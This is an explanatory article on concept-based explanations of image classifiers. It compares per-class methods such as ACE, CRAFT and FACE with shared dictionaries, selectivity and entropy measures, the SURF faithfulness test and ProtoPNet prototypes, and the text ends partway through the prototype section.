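# Class-specific and shared concepts in explanations of neural networks

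## What it means for a concept to belong to one class

An image classifier assigns a picture a label, or class, from a fixed list, such as "police van" or "beagle". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through millions of multiplications and additions that people can't interpret as a reason. Concept-based explanations try to give the reason in terms of features people recognise, such as wheels, fur or the lettering on a car door. Many methods for producing these explanations tie each feature to one class. They treat police van wheels and school bus wheels as separate concepts, although the network may compute a single wheel feature and use it for both classes. Researchers call concepts tied to one class "class-specific", but they use the term for at least three different properties, and a concept can have one of these without the others.

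### Classifiers, heat maps and concepts

AlexNet, a network from 2012, is small by later standards, but its successors use the same kinds of parts. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes its layout. An image enters as a grid of pixels and passes through a series of layers. The first five are convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across their input. Each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. The first layer has 96 filters and the fifth has 256. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each follow, and then an output layer of 1,000 neurons, one for each category of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

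A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one whole filter map (also called a channel or feature map). The number that a unit produces for a given image is its activation; for a filter map, researchers usually take the average over all positions. The activations of the output layer are the logits, one raw score per class, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. The class with the largest logit wins. From the last hidden layer to a logit is a short step. If x is the list of activations in that layer, the logit of a class is

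z = w·x + s,

where the weights w and the constant s belong to that class and training has fixed both.

A heat map, the older way to explain a network's decision, colours each pixel by its influence on the score. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) objects that this shows where the important pixels lie but not which feature the network found there. A bright patch on the lower half of a van could stand for the wheel, the black of the tyre or the road beneath it. Viewers tend to decide for themselves which feature it was. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which people who saw identical pixel-level explanations confidently found evidence for contradictory conclusions. A concept-based explanation instead lists features that recur across many images and scores the importance of each. For one ImageNet classifier,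 Ghorbani and colleagues found that the tyre and the police logo mattered for the class "police van" and that the asphalt under the van did not.

Assigning such a number to the concept of a wheel requires finding where the network represents wheels. Sometimes a single unit represents the concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported wheel detectors in the later layers of the classifier InceptionV1, along with connections that combine wheel and window detectors into a car detector. They also found a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible feature in common. Because of units like this, which they call polysemantic, researchers often look instead for a concept as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of the units in a layer. Images can activate this combination to different degrees.

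Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding such directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary V:

x ≈ uV, with u = ReLU(Wx + b).

The rows of V are the candidate concepts, u holds one coefficient for each of them, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W, b and V until the sum is close to x while most coefficients are zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) keep most coefficients at zero by penalizing their total size, while Parchami-Araghi and colleagues keep only the largest few. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers. Lim and colleagues use 49,152 entries for activations of 768 numbers. Training needs no class labels, so no entry is initially tied to a class.

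When an activation in the last hidden layer is written as a weighted sum of concept vectors, each class's logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions, plus a bias term and the reconstruction error's effect. A concept with vector v and coefficient u adds u(w·v) to the logit of the class with weights w, and this amount is called the concept contribution. Contributions from concepts in earlier layers are harder to calculate, and most methods only estimate them.

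### Origin, activity and effect

Calling a wheel concept class-specific can be a claim about its origin, its activity or its effect. It can mean that the concept's examples all came from pictures of one class, that the concept is active only on images of one class, or that it contributes only to the logit of one class. A wheel concept can be class-specific in one of these senses but not in the others.

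Suppose someone cuts wheel patches out of police van photographs and averages the activations that the patches produce. The resulting direction comes from a single class, but neither its activity nor its effect is specific to police vans. A school bus has similar wheels, so a photograph of one will very probably activate the same direction, and if the bus class has a positive weight on wheels, that activation will raise the bus logit.

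A concept's activity can also be specific to one class when its effect is not. For example, ImageNet has a class for paddlewheels, the bladed wheels that drive old river steamers. A dictionary learned from images of all classes might contain an entry for the wooden blades, which hardly any other class would activate. On a picture of a steamer, however, this entry might raise the logits of other boats as well as that of "paddlewheel", and lower the logit of "school bus".

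A unit can be specific to one class in its effect but not in its activation. Suppose a wheel unit is active on every vehicle, and its final weight is set to zero for all classes except police van. The unit is as active on buses as before, but on a picture of a bus it can change only the police van score, which is for the wrong class. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this pattern, but a designer can impose it by fixing the weights.

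In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) extracted ten concepts from images of beagles alone and measured how each one changed the beagle logit and the logit of a rival class. When the rival was the English foxhound, which their network often confuses with the beagle, several important concepts raised both logits strongly, so the two effects partly cancelled in the difference between the scores. Visser and colleagues read these concepts as evidence for hounds or dogs in general. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, the same ten concepts mostly favoured the beagle. Concepts extracted from one class therefore affected the logits of several classes, and how one-sided they looked depended on the rival. The example comes from one network, and because ten concepts reproduce the activations only roughly, Visser and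 colleagues trust the order and sign of their scores more than the exact sizes.

Such overlap is normal, given the formula for a contribution. For a concept to affect only one logit, w·v would have to be exactly zero for every other class, which almost never happens in an ordinary final layer. Specificity of effect is therefore a matter of degree, and supporting a claim about it requires numbers for more than one class.

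### Why methods tie concepts to classes

People usually ask about one class, such as what in an image led the network to label it "police van". Visser and colleagues observe that importance scores typically address this question rather than why the network preferred one class to another. Ghorbani and colleagues also define importance by class, calling a concept important for a class if it must be present for that class's images to be predicted correctly. They score concepts with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures the fraction of a class's images for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the class's score. It is natural to collect the concepts to be scored for police vans from pictures of police vans. But the explanation of one class can include concepts shared with others. For example, the same wheel concept can help explain both the van and the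 bus predictions, with a different contribution to each.

Each unit in the output layer is trained to stand for exactly one class. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) excludes this layer from its measurements of class selectivity because it is selective by definition. Among the layers before it, deeper ones tend to be more selective. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports no class-selective neurons in shallow layers and most of them in deep ones. But this trend doesn't mean that each class has its own unit. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units for 1,000 classes, so if each unit served a single class, at least 744 classes would have none. The later layers have to tell classes apart by combinations, and different combinations can share parts. For example, wheels with yellow paint point to a school bus, and wheels with a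 logo point to a police van.

A short list of concepts for one class is also easier to read and takes less computation to score than a large shared dictionary. Ghorbani and colleagues found 50 images of a class sufficient for their method, ACE, and a person can read the ten beagle concepts in a minute. The shared dictionaries of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues have 8,192 or 16,384 entries, and importance scores designed for short lists take far more computation at that size. One such score, used by a per-class method called CRAFT, estimates importance by switching random subsets of concepts off and measuring how the logit changes. CRAFT draws 32 rounds of samples for its few concepts per class. With the large dictionary, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had to limit this to four rounds, which still took more than 32,000 passes through the network for each image.

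This saving helps someone who wants to understand one class, but it largely disappears for a whole network. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a visual tool for non-experts that relies on ACE, lists the linear growth of concepts with the number of classes as a design problem. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues gave CRAFT 16 concepts per class when they ran it for comparison. Over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet that makes 16,000, about as many as in their larger shared dictionary, but the 16,000 concepts don't show whether the wheels of one class and the wheels of another are the same feature. Someone who wants to know why the network confuses two classes needs that information, and *ConceptExplainer* lists finding the causes of confusion as a use for shared concepts.

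Finally, datasets come sorted by class. ImageNet has sets of images for police vans and school buses, but not for wheels. Researchers have used annotations of object parts to test whether a concept picks out the same thing in every image. According to Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, these annotations cover few classes, define parts separately for each class, and omit features that a network may well have learned, such as a ship's mast. Tests based on these annotations favour concepts that follow the same divisions as the labels.

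All but one of these reasons are about convenience or presentation. The exception concerns the output layer, where nobody needs to search for concepts. None of the reasons establishes that hidden features belong to single classes, and shared features appear readily when researchers stop restricting each concept to one class. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a search for concepts across all classes of an animal dataset at once, which found a grass texture that was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

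### Two measures of activity

Whether a unit is active on one class or on many is something one can count. The class selectivity index compares a unit's strongest class with all the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class, took the largest of these class means, M, and the mean over the remaining classes, R, and computed

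SI = (M − R) / (M + R).

For units whose activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0, when the unit's average response is the same for every class, to 1, when the unit responds to only one class. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit never becomes active.

Concept-label entropy uses the whole distribution over classes. For each class, one adds up the concept's activation over the images with that label and divides by its total activation over all images. The result, p, is the share of the concept's activity that falls on the class, and

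H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the classes and the logarithm is the natural one. If all the activity falls on one class, H is 0. If it spreads evenly over 1,000 classes, H is log 1,000, or about 6.91. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues apply the measure to the entries of their dictionaries and find both narrow and widely shared ones.

The two measures behave very differently for an idealised unit that has the same mean activation for n of 1,000 classes and zero activation for the others, with equally many images in each class. The mean over the 999 classes other than the one chosen as the maximum is (n − 1)/999 of the largest mean, so the index is SI = (1,000 − n)/(998 + n), while the entropy is log n.

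| Classes the unit responds to (n) | Selectivity index | Concept-label entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 4.61 |
| 334 | 0.50 | 5.81 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6.91 |

A wheel unit that responds equally to three kinds of vehicle scores 0.996, almost the same as a perfectly selective unit. The index still exceeds 0.8 when a unit responds equally to a hundred classes, and it falls to one half only when the unit responds to a third of the classes. It stays high because R is an average, and averaging 99 active classes with 900 silent ones gives a small value. The index therefore also depends on the number of classes in the dataset. In a dataset of ten classes, a unit that responds equally to three of them scores only 0.64.

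The same average also hides weak responses to many classes. A unit with a mean activation of 1 on the class it responds to most and 0.01 on each of the other 999 has an index of 0.98. Yet that top class accounts for only about 9 percent of the unit's total activity, and the unit's entropy is 6.58, close to the maximum. A high selectivity index therefore shows only that the mean for one class is well above the average of the rest. The unit may not be specific to that class, and other classes may have means just as high.

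A real unit can score almost as high on a class selectivity index for a second class as for its top class. Gale and colleagues computed the index for AlexNet's units twice, once for the class with the highest mean and once for the runner-up. In the second fully connected layer, one unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw". Such near-ties are typical of that layer, where the average was 0.848 for the best class and 0.831 for the second best. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* defines class selectivity differently, but a neuron with a "high" value under its definition may still respond to as many as 19 classes.

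Entropy avoids the dilution but cannot separate a shared concept from a polysemantic unit. A unit that responds to wheels on ten kinds of vehicle can have exactly the same entropy as one that responds to ten unrelated things, so telling them apart requires looking at the images. Entropy also depends on which images are included. Lim and colleagues compute it from the images that activate a concept most strongly, whereas Parchami-Araghi and colleagues sum over the whole dataset. A broadly active concept can look narrow if the list of top images is short. For example, ten images carry at most ten labels, so the entropy cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30.

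The index and the entropy are calculated without logits, so they don't measure a unit's effect on class scores. A unit with an index of 1 and an entropy of 0 is active on only one class, but on images of that class it can still raise or lower the score of any other class, depending on the weights that follow it. A high index doesn't imply a large effect either. When Morcos and colleagues switched units off one at a time, class selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's output depended on each unit.

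## Concepts extracted from the images of one class, as in ACE and CRAFT

ACE and CRAFT look for concepts only in the images of a single class. In TCAV, an older method, users supply a concept from outside the class, and only the calculation of the concept's importance is specific to one class.

### TCAV: a concept supplied by the user

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) to test a trained network for concepts that nobody named during training. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a network scores pictures for "doctor", and TCAV can test whether the concept "woman" mattered for that score.

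To test for wheels, a user collects pictures of wheels and some random pictures, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. As Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, explain, the weights of this classifier are the concept activation vector, v. It points from the random pictures towards the wheels. For a class such as "bus", the TCAV score is then

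TCAV = (number of bus images with ∇z·v > 0) / (number of bus images),

where ∇z is the gradient of the bus logit z with respect to the activations of the layer. The product ∇z·v is positive when a small step along v raises the logit.

The vector v is the same for every class, so the user can score one wheel concept for buses, trucks and police vans. The score is crude, however, because it counts the images for which moving along v raises the logit and ignores the size of the increase. In the last hidden layer, the logit is w·x + s, so its gradient is w for every image. The product w·v is then positive for all the images or for none, and the score can only be 1 or 0. A concept that adds 3 to the logit gets the same score as one that adds 0.1.

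A bigger drawback is that somebody has to think of the concept first and find examples of it. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that people may choose the wrong concepts and that the possible concepts are unlimited. Kim and colleagues had listed identifying concepts automatically as future work.

### ACE: clusters of image segments

ACE (automated concept-based explanations) finds examples of concepts automatically by searching images of the class under study. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in the classifier Inception-V3. For each class they took 50 training images and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. This produced about 7,250 segments per class. They enlarged each segment to the network's input size, filled the space around it with grey, and recorded its activations in a late layer.

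Segments with similar activations should show similar things, so ACE groups segments by their activations using the K-means algorithm, which assigns each one to the nearest of 25 cluster centres. It keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards clusters that are small or come from very few images. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and ACE uses its segments as examples to compute the concept's TCAV score for the class.

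ACE's cleaning step depends on the class as much as the choice of images does. Asphalt appears in nearly every picture of a police van, so it forms a cluster that ACE keeps. If grass appears in only one of the 50 pictures, ACE discards it as unrelated to the class, even if the network uses a grass feature for dozens of animals.

People found the resulting clusters coherent. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of six images and asked which one did not belong. The participants were right 99 percent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 percent for hand-labelled concepts. When the five most important concepts were removed, the network misclassified more than 80 percent of the images it had previously classified correctly. Surprisingly, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of 50 training images that the researchers inspected, 48 contained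 a jersey.

ACE sometimes splits what looks like one concept into several. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three differently or they should count as one. The same question arises for similar concepts from different classes, and ACE does not compare these. Its settings also vary between applications. *ConceptExplainer*, for instance, runs ACE on an earlier layer and with 10 clusters per class.

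### CRAFT: factorising the activations of one class

K-means puts each segment into exactly one cluster, so a segment showing a wheel under a yellow door has to count as either a wheel or a door. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) criticise ACE for this and for the grey filling, which can bias the activations. CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorization) instead lets each piece of an image contain several concepts in different amounts.

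It starts from the images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not the label agrees, because the purpose is to explain the network, including its mistakes. CRAFT cuts random crops from these images, enlarges them and records their activations in a late layer. With n crops and p units, the result is a table A with n rows and p columns. The units have non-negative activations, which allows non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF):

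A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative number in U or W.

The algorithm looks for the U and W that make the squared difference between the two sides as small as possible. W has r columns, each of which is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one crop contains. The activation a of a single crop is therefore approximately

a ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + uᵣwᵣ.

This is the same kind of sum that a sparse autoencoder produces, but with a small dictionary, often of 25 vectors, fitted to one class. Since nothing in the sum is negative, concepts cannot cancel one another, and they tend to be parts that people recognise. For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and solves for the amounts u.

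For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues extracted concepts that seem to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the engine and the blade have much to do with chainsaws. Heads and jeans appear in pictures of many other classes, and the list does not show whether the network uses the same features for those classes.

Some vectors mix several things. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's later layers, which gradually merge the images of a class so that the output layer can separate them from the rest. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer to get sub-concepts. Repeating this step gives a hierarchy. Fel and colleagues regard the class itself as the top of this hierarchy, because its images form a cluster in the output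 layer and the initial factorisation splits that cluster.

CRAFT then scores the concepts with Sobol indices, a tool for finding out which inputs of a calculation cause its output to vary. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number M between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and passes it through the rest of the network to get the class logit Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

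The numerator is the average variance remaining in the logit when every multiplier except concept i's stays fixed. An index near 1 means that the concept, alone or in combination with others, accounts for nearly all the variation. The formula uses only one class's logit.

Fel and colleagues tested the importance rankings by removing concepts in order of importance and recording how fast the logit fell, using more than 100,000 images. The logit fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. CRAFT can also trace a concept back to the pixels that activated it, which gives one heat map per concept.

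### What CRAFT's human studies measured

Fel and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's output, using a procedure described in an appendix to *CRAFT*. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk completed three training sessions. In each, they saw five images with the network's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the network's output for seven new images without explanations. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. The utility score for each kind is the average accuracy of the participants who saw it, divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

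The study covered three tasks: finding a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, learning how a network identifies leaves that non-experts cannot tell apart, and understanding a network's errors on kit foxes and red foxes.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
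| CRAFT with heat maps per concept | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the husky task, accuracy averaged about 94 percent with CRAFT and 62 percent without explanations. The advantage on leaves was small, and on foxes no explanation beat the baseline. Two kinds of fox share most of their visible parts, so lists of important parts may not help people tell them apart. The result is only weak evidence for that, because heat maps did not help on the foxes either.

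A separate study with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people tested how coherent the concepts are. Participants saw five crops, four showing one concept and one showing another, and had to find the odd one out. With CRAFT's concepts, the experts were right in 70 percent of cases and the others in 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With sub-concepts, these figures rose to 75 and 67 percent, but only the gain among non-experts was statistically significant. The odd crop always came from the same class as the rest, so the experiment supports the claim that a concept is distinct from others within its class but did not test whether it differs from the concepts of another class.

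### Comparing vectors from different classes

If CRAFT produces a wheel vector for buses and another for trucks, its output does not link them. The factorisation returns its vectors in no meaningful order, so the third bus vector has no particular relation to the third truck vector. One could compare two vectors from the same layer by measuring the angle between them, but that angle also depends on what else the pictures contain.

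Suppose a network represents wheels, yellow paint and cargo beds by three perpendicular directions a, b and c, each of length 1. If every bus crop shows wheels and yellow paint in the same proportion, the single vector a + b reproduces all the bus activations perfectly. Likewise, a + c may be enough for the trucks. People looking at the crops could call both vectors "wheel". But the cosine of the angle between them is only 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, even though the network uses a single wheel feature for both classes. Small crops reduce the problem because some will show a wheel without yellow paint, but features that always appear together will still merge.

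NMF can also have several equally good solutions for the same activations. Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs, but warn in the appendix to *CRAFT* that the solution is not guaranteed to be unique. A difference between two vectors could therefore come from the network, the choice of images or the algorithm.

Clustering and factorisation work on any set of images, so a per-class method's concepts come from one class only because the method uses that class's images. Grobrügge and colleagues note that users of their method can choose the images of one class or the entire training set. Extracting from the entire set gives all classes one common list of concepts.

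### A bus, a truck and the margin between them

Even a perfectly clear wheel vector can leave out what decides between two classes. Take a photograph on which a network has found two concepts, with these contributions to two logits:

| Concept | Added to "bus" | Added to "truck" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Yellow | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The network predicts "bus" by a margin of 2. An explanation of the bus logit ranks wheel first, since it contributes 3 of the 5 points. The gap is wider with Sobol indices, which for a simple sum like this one are proportional to the squares of the contributions, so wheel gets 9/13, or 0.69, and yellow gets 4/13, or 0.31. Yet yellow accounts for the whole margin. If bus and truck were the only classes, softmax would give "bus" a probability of 0.88. Removing the wheel would leave logits of 2 and 0 and the same probability,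 while removing the yellow would leave both logits at 3 and lower the probability to 0.5.

The usual deletion test, which measures how fast the bus logit falls as concepts are removed, would not reveal the problem. Removing the wheel lowers the bus logit by 3, and removing the yellow lowers it by only 2. The test therefore confirms that wheel ranks first, which is correct for the bus logit.

Whether the wheel matters to the decision depends on which class "bus" is compared with. Neither concept adds anything to "beagle", so "bus" leads it by 5 points, 3 of which come from the wheel. Visser and colleagues found the same dependence in a real network with their beagle concepts. Scoring the bus concepts against two logits, as they did, would be enough to show that the wheel cancels out.

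A dictionary fitted only to bus pictures has no vectors for features that buses lack, and no method of scoring its entries can supply them. The absence of such a feature can still affect the classification. Suppose a photograph of a yellow bus scores 5 for "bus" and 3 for "truck", and a cargo bed would add 4 to the truck logit. With a cargo bed, "truck" would win by 7 to 5, so the absence of one is part of why the network calls the photograph a bus.

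### How far a limited claim goes

One can defend per-class extraction on the grounds that it limits the scope of an explanation without claiming that any concept is exclusive to the class. For example, the finding that wheels raise the bus score is compatible with wheels also raising the truck score.

This defence holds when the question concerns one class. If jerseys matter for "basketball", the network depends on something other than the ball, whether or not it also uses jerseys for other sports. In a similar example from Fel and colleagues, a network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traced the shovel score to concepts that look like dirt and ski pants, which are common in pictures of people clearing snow. The concepts for "shovel" alone are enough to show that the network associates shovels with winter clothing.

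The defence fails when someone uses the list to answer a question about several classes. As the example shows, the list doesn't give a good explanation of why the network chose "bus" over "truck". An engineer who weakens the wheel feature to correct an error on buses also can't use the list to predict what will happen to trucks. Even calling a concept "important" may be an overstatement if the word means, as it does for Ghorbani and colleagues, that the correct prediction needs the concept. In the example, wheel has the highest score, but the network still predicts "bus" without the wheels.

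### FACE: matching the predictions as well as the activations

CRAFT's factorisation minimises the error in the activations, but a small error can change the prediction a great deal if it lies in a direction to which the output layer is sensitive. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty for such changes. Their method minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ·KL(p‖q),

where p is the list of class probabilities that the network computes from the true activations and q the list it computes from the rebuilt ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two lists agree and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A small divergence guarantees similar probabilities, since the absolute differences between p and q add up to at most √(2·KL).

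Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT, using 25 concepts per class. For the ImageNet classes they tested, the divergence was lower with FACE than with CRAFT, at 0.220 versus 0.240 in ResNet-34 and 0.221 versus 0.400 in MobileNetV2. They also tested pictures of trains from the COCO dataset, all of which ResNet-34 had classified correctly. All of them kept the right label after FACE's reconstruction, but only 40 percent did after CRAFT's. The two methods can also rank different concepts as most important. For "rabbit", CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur of the body first.

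Because p and q cover every class, FACE takes rival classes into account more than CRAFT does. If bus and truck were the only classes, a reconstruction that lost the wheel would change both logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged, so the penalty would favour keeping yellow. But FACE still works class by class, extracting vectors from the images of one class without comparing them with those of another. Bhusal and colleagues list this class-by-class approach as a limitation, and they did not test whether people understand the new concepts as well as the old ones.

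### Contrasting two classes

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, address rival classes directly. They begin with their own per-class method, which selects the image regions that support a class and factorises their activations into six concepts. For each concept, they find the most similar crop in a set of 50,000 images. They then join the six crops into one picture and check whether the network assigns it to the class.

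This worked for 94.1 percent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. It still worked for 71 percent when the crops came only from images that the network had assigned to other classes. In one case, pieces of pictures labelled balloon, racket, volleyball, wooden spoon and rugby ball together made a "basketball". Features extracted for one class therefore often have close matches in pictures of other classes, even when their combination points to that one class. The figure was lower in other settings and fell to 30 percent in an earlier layer of the same network.

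The per-class concepts were of little use for telling Alaskan malamutes from Siberian huskies. For a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist manipulated images, the two breeds' lists were almost the same, consisting mostly of noses, eyes, ears and fur. The network also misclassified the joined malamute crops, giving "Eskimo dog" a probability of 0.37, "Siberian husky" 0.16 and "Alaskan malamute" 0.14.

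Herdt and Otero Baguer trained a linear classifier to separate the activations that support the malamute from those that support the husky. For an activation x at one position of an image, it computes z = w·x + b, which is positive on the malamute side. They replaced each x with max(z, 0)·x, which sets activations on the husky side to zero and gives more weight to those far on the malamute side. They then factorised the result into six new concepts. Three of these had not appeared before: dog feet on grass, grass alone, and what look like the tops of human heads. The network now gave the joined crops a probability of 0.50 for "Alaskan malamute".

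Neither grass nor a nearby person determines a dog's breed, so the contrast suggested a bias. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested this by pasting a person into 60 images that the network had classified as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and that of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch of the same shape lowered both probabilities only slightly. The person was cut from an image that the network had classified as a malamute, so other details of the cut-out may have contributed. Still, the test shows an effect that neither per-class list had suggested.

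Contrasting has its own limits. Multiplying x by a number keeps or discards the whole activation, including any part that both classes share, and several of the new husky concepts still showed parts of dogs' heads. The dividing direction also doesn't always control the decision. When Herdt and Otero Baguer shifted activations from one class towards another along it, the standard ResNet-50 switched to the target class with a confidence of at least 0.1 in only about 34 percent of the pairs they tried. Covering every ordered pair of ImageNet classes would take roughly a million comparisons. Since each pair gets its own concepts, it also becomes harder to tell which ones are the same.

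### SURF: checking the scores of all classes

Another approach keeps the extraction unchanged and tests how well the concepts of all classes together reproduce the network's output. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that earlier tests make explanations look more faithful than they are. Deletion tests set concepts to zero, which may not remove them cleanly and can produce activations unlike the network's normal ones. Other tests rebuild the activation from the concepts and run the rest of the original network on it, so they never use the importance scores shown to the reader.

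Their measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), uses only what the explanation contains. For each class i, it calculates how much of each of the class's concepts is present in the activation, multiplies each amount by the concept's importance, and adds the results:

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁uᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂uᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖuᵢₖ.

It does this for every class on every test image and compares the results with the true logits. One of its two error measures is the average absolute difference between logits. The other converts both sets of logits into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0 when the probabilities agree and 1 when they do not overlap. In a per-class explanation, the bus concepts must therefore give the right bus score for a picture of a truck as well as for a picture of a bus.

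Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF itself on explanations whose quality they knew in advance, using a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects and animals. In the perfect explanation, each class had one concept, whose direction was that of the class's weight vector in the output layer and whose importance was the vector's length. They then randomized the importances, and finally the directions too. The error should be zero for the perfect explanation and rise at each step. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. A test from an earlier method, ICE, still gave a perfect result with random importances because it does not use them. A test from ConceptSHAP, the method of *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ranked the explanations in the wrong order, with the right class predicted for 9 percent of images using the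 perfect explanation and 97.6 percent using the fully random one.

The perfect explanation in this check is a copy of the output layer's weights, with a separate vector for each class and no shared vectors. An explanation can therefore be faithful without sharing vectors between classes, though people learn very little from this one.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class:

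| Method | Images used for extraction | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | All classes | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | One class | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | One class | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | One class | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | One class | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | All classes | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | One class | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT's error is almost the same as that of the random explanation, although CRAFT picks the right top class for nine images in ten. Kumar and Ahuja's explanation is that per-class methods fit vectors to the images of one class, and these vectors describe the images of other classes badly, so the scores they produce there are wrong. Part of CRAFT's error may also come from its units, because a Sobol index is a share of variance and not an amount of logit. Units cannot be the whole reason, because rescaling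 all the scores by the same factor would not change the order of the classes, and CRAFT's order had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true one.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing concepts between classes, since one of the two methods that extract concepts from all classes ranked first and the other second to last. MCD and HU-MCD, the method of Grobrügge and colleagues, did fairly well with separate concepts for each class. They represent a concept by several directions and also keep a remainder that no reader can interpret. CRAFT improved only marginally or got worse as the number of concepts increased. SURF applies only to the final layer, where logits are sums, so it cannot test the sub-concepts that CRAFT finds in earlier layers.

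## Prototypes owned by one class and prototypes shared between classes

ACE and CRAFT explain an already trained network, so their concepts may not match what the network computes. Prototype networks make the concepts part of the classifier. They compare patches of a new image with stored vectors, called prototypes, and use the results to calculate the class scores. ProtoPNet, the first widely used design, gave each class its own prototypes, and several later designs let classes share them.

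### ProtoPNet: ten prototypes for every class

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, in *This Looks Like That*. They tested it on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. Birdwatchers might recognise a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of other clay-colored sparrows they have seen, and ProtoPNet's explanations take the same form.

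Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position holds a vector z that represents one patch of the image. A prototype p is a vector of the same length, and its similarity score for the image is

g(p) = max over all patches z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)],

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite. The score depends only on the patch closest to the prototype. If ε is small enough to ignore, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.40, and one of 0.01 gives 4.62.

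Each class has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species. A final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of all the scores. Chen and colleagues show the calculation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head scored 6.499 on a head prototype of that species, and the weight was 1.180, so this prototype added 7.669 to the species' logit. A wing prototype added 4.950, and the logit came to 32.736. The logit for the red-cockaded woodpecker was 16.886, and the three prototypes shown for that species added between 2.1 and 2.6 each.

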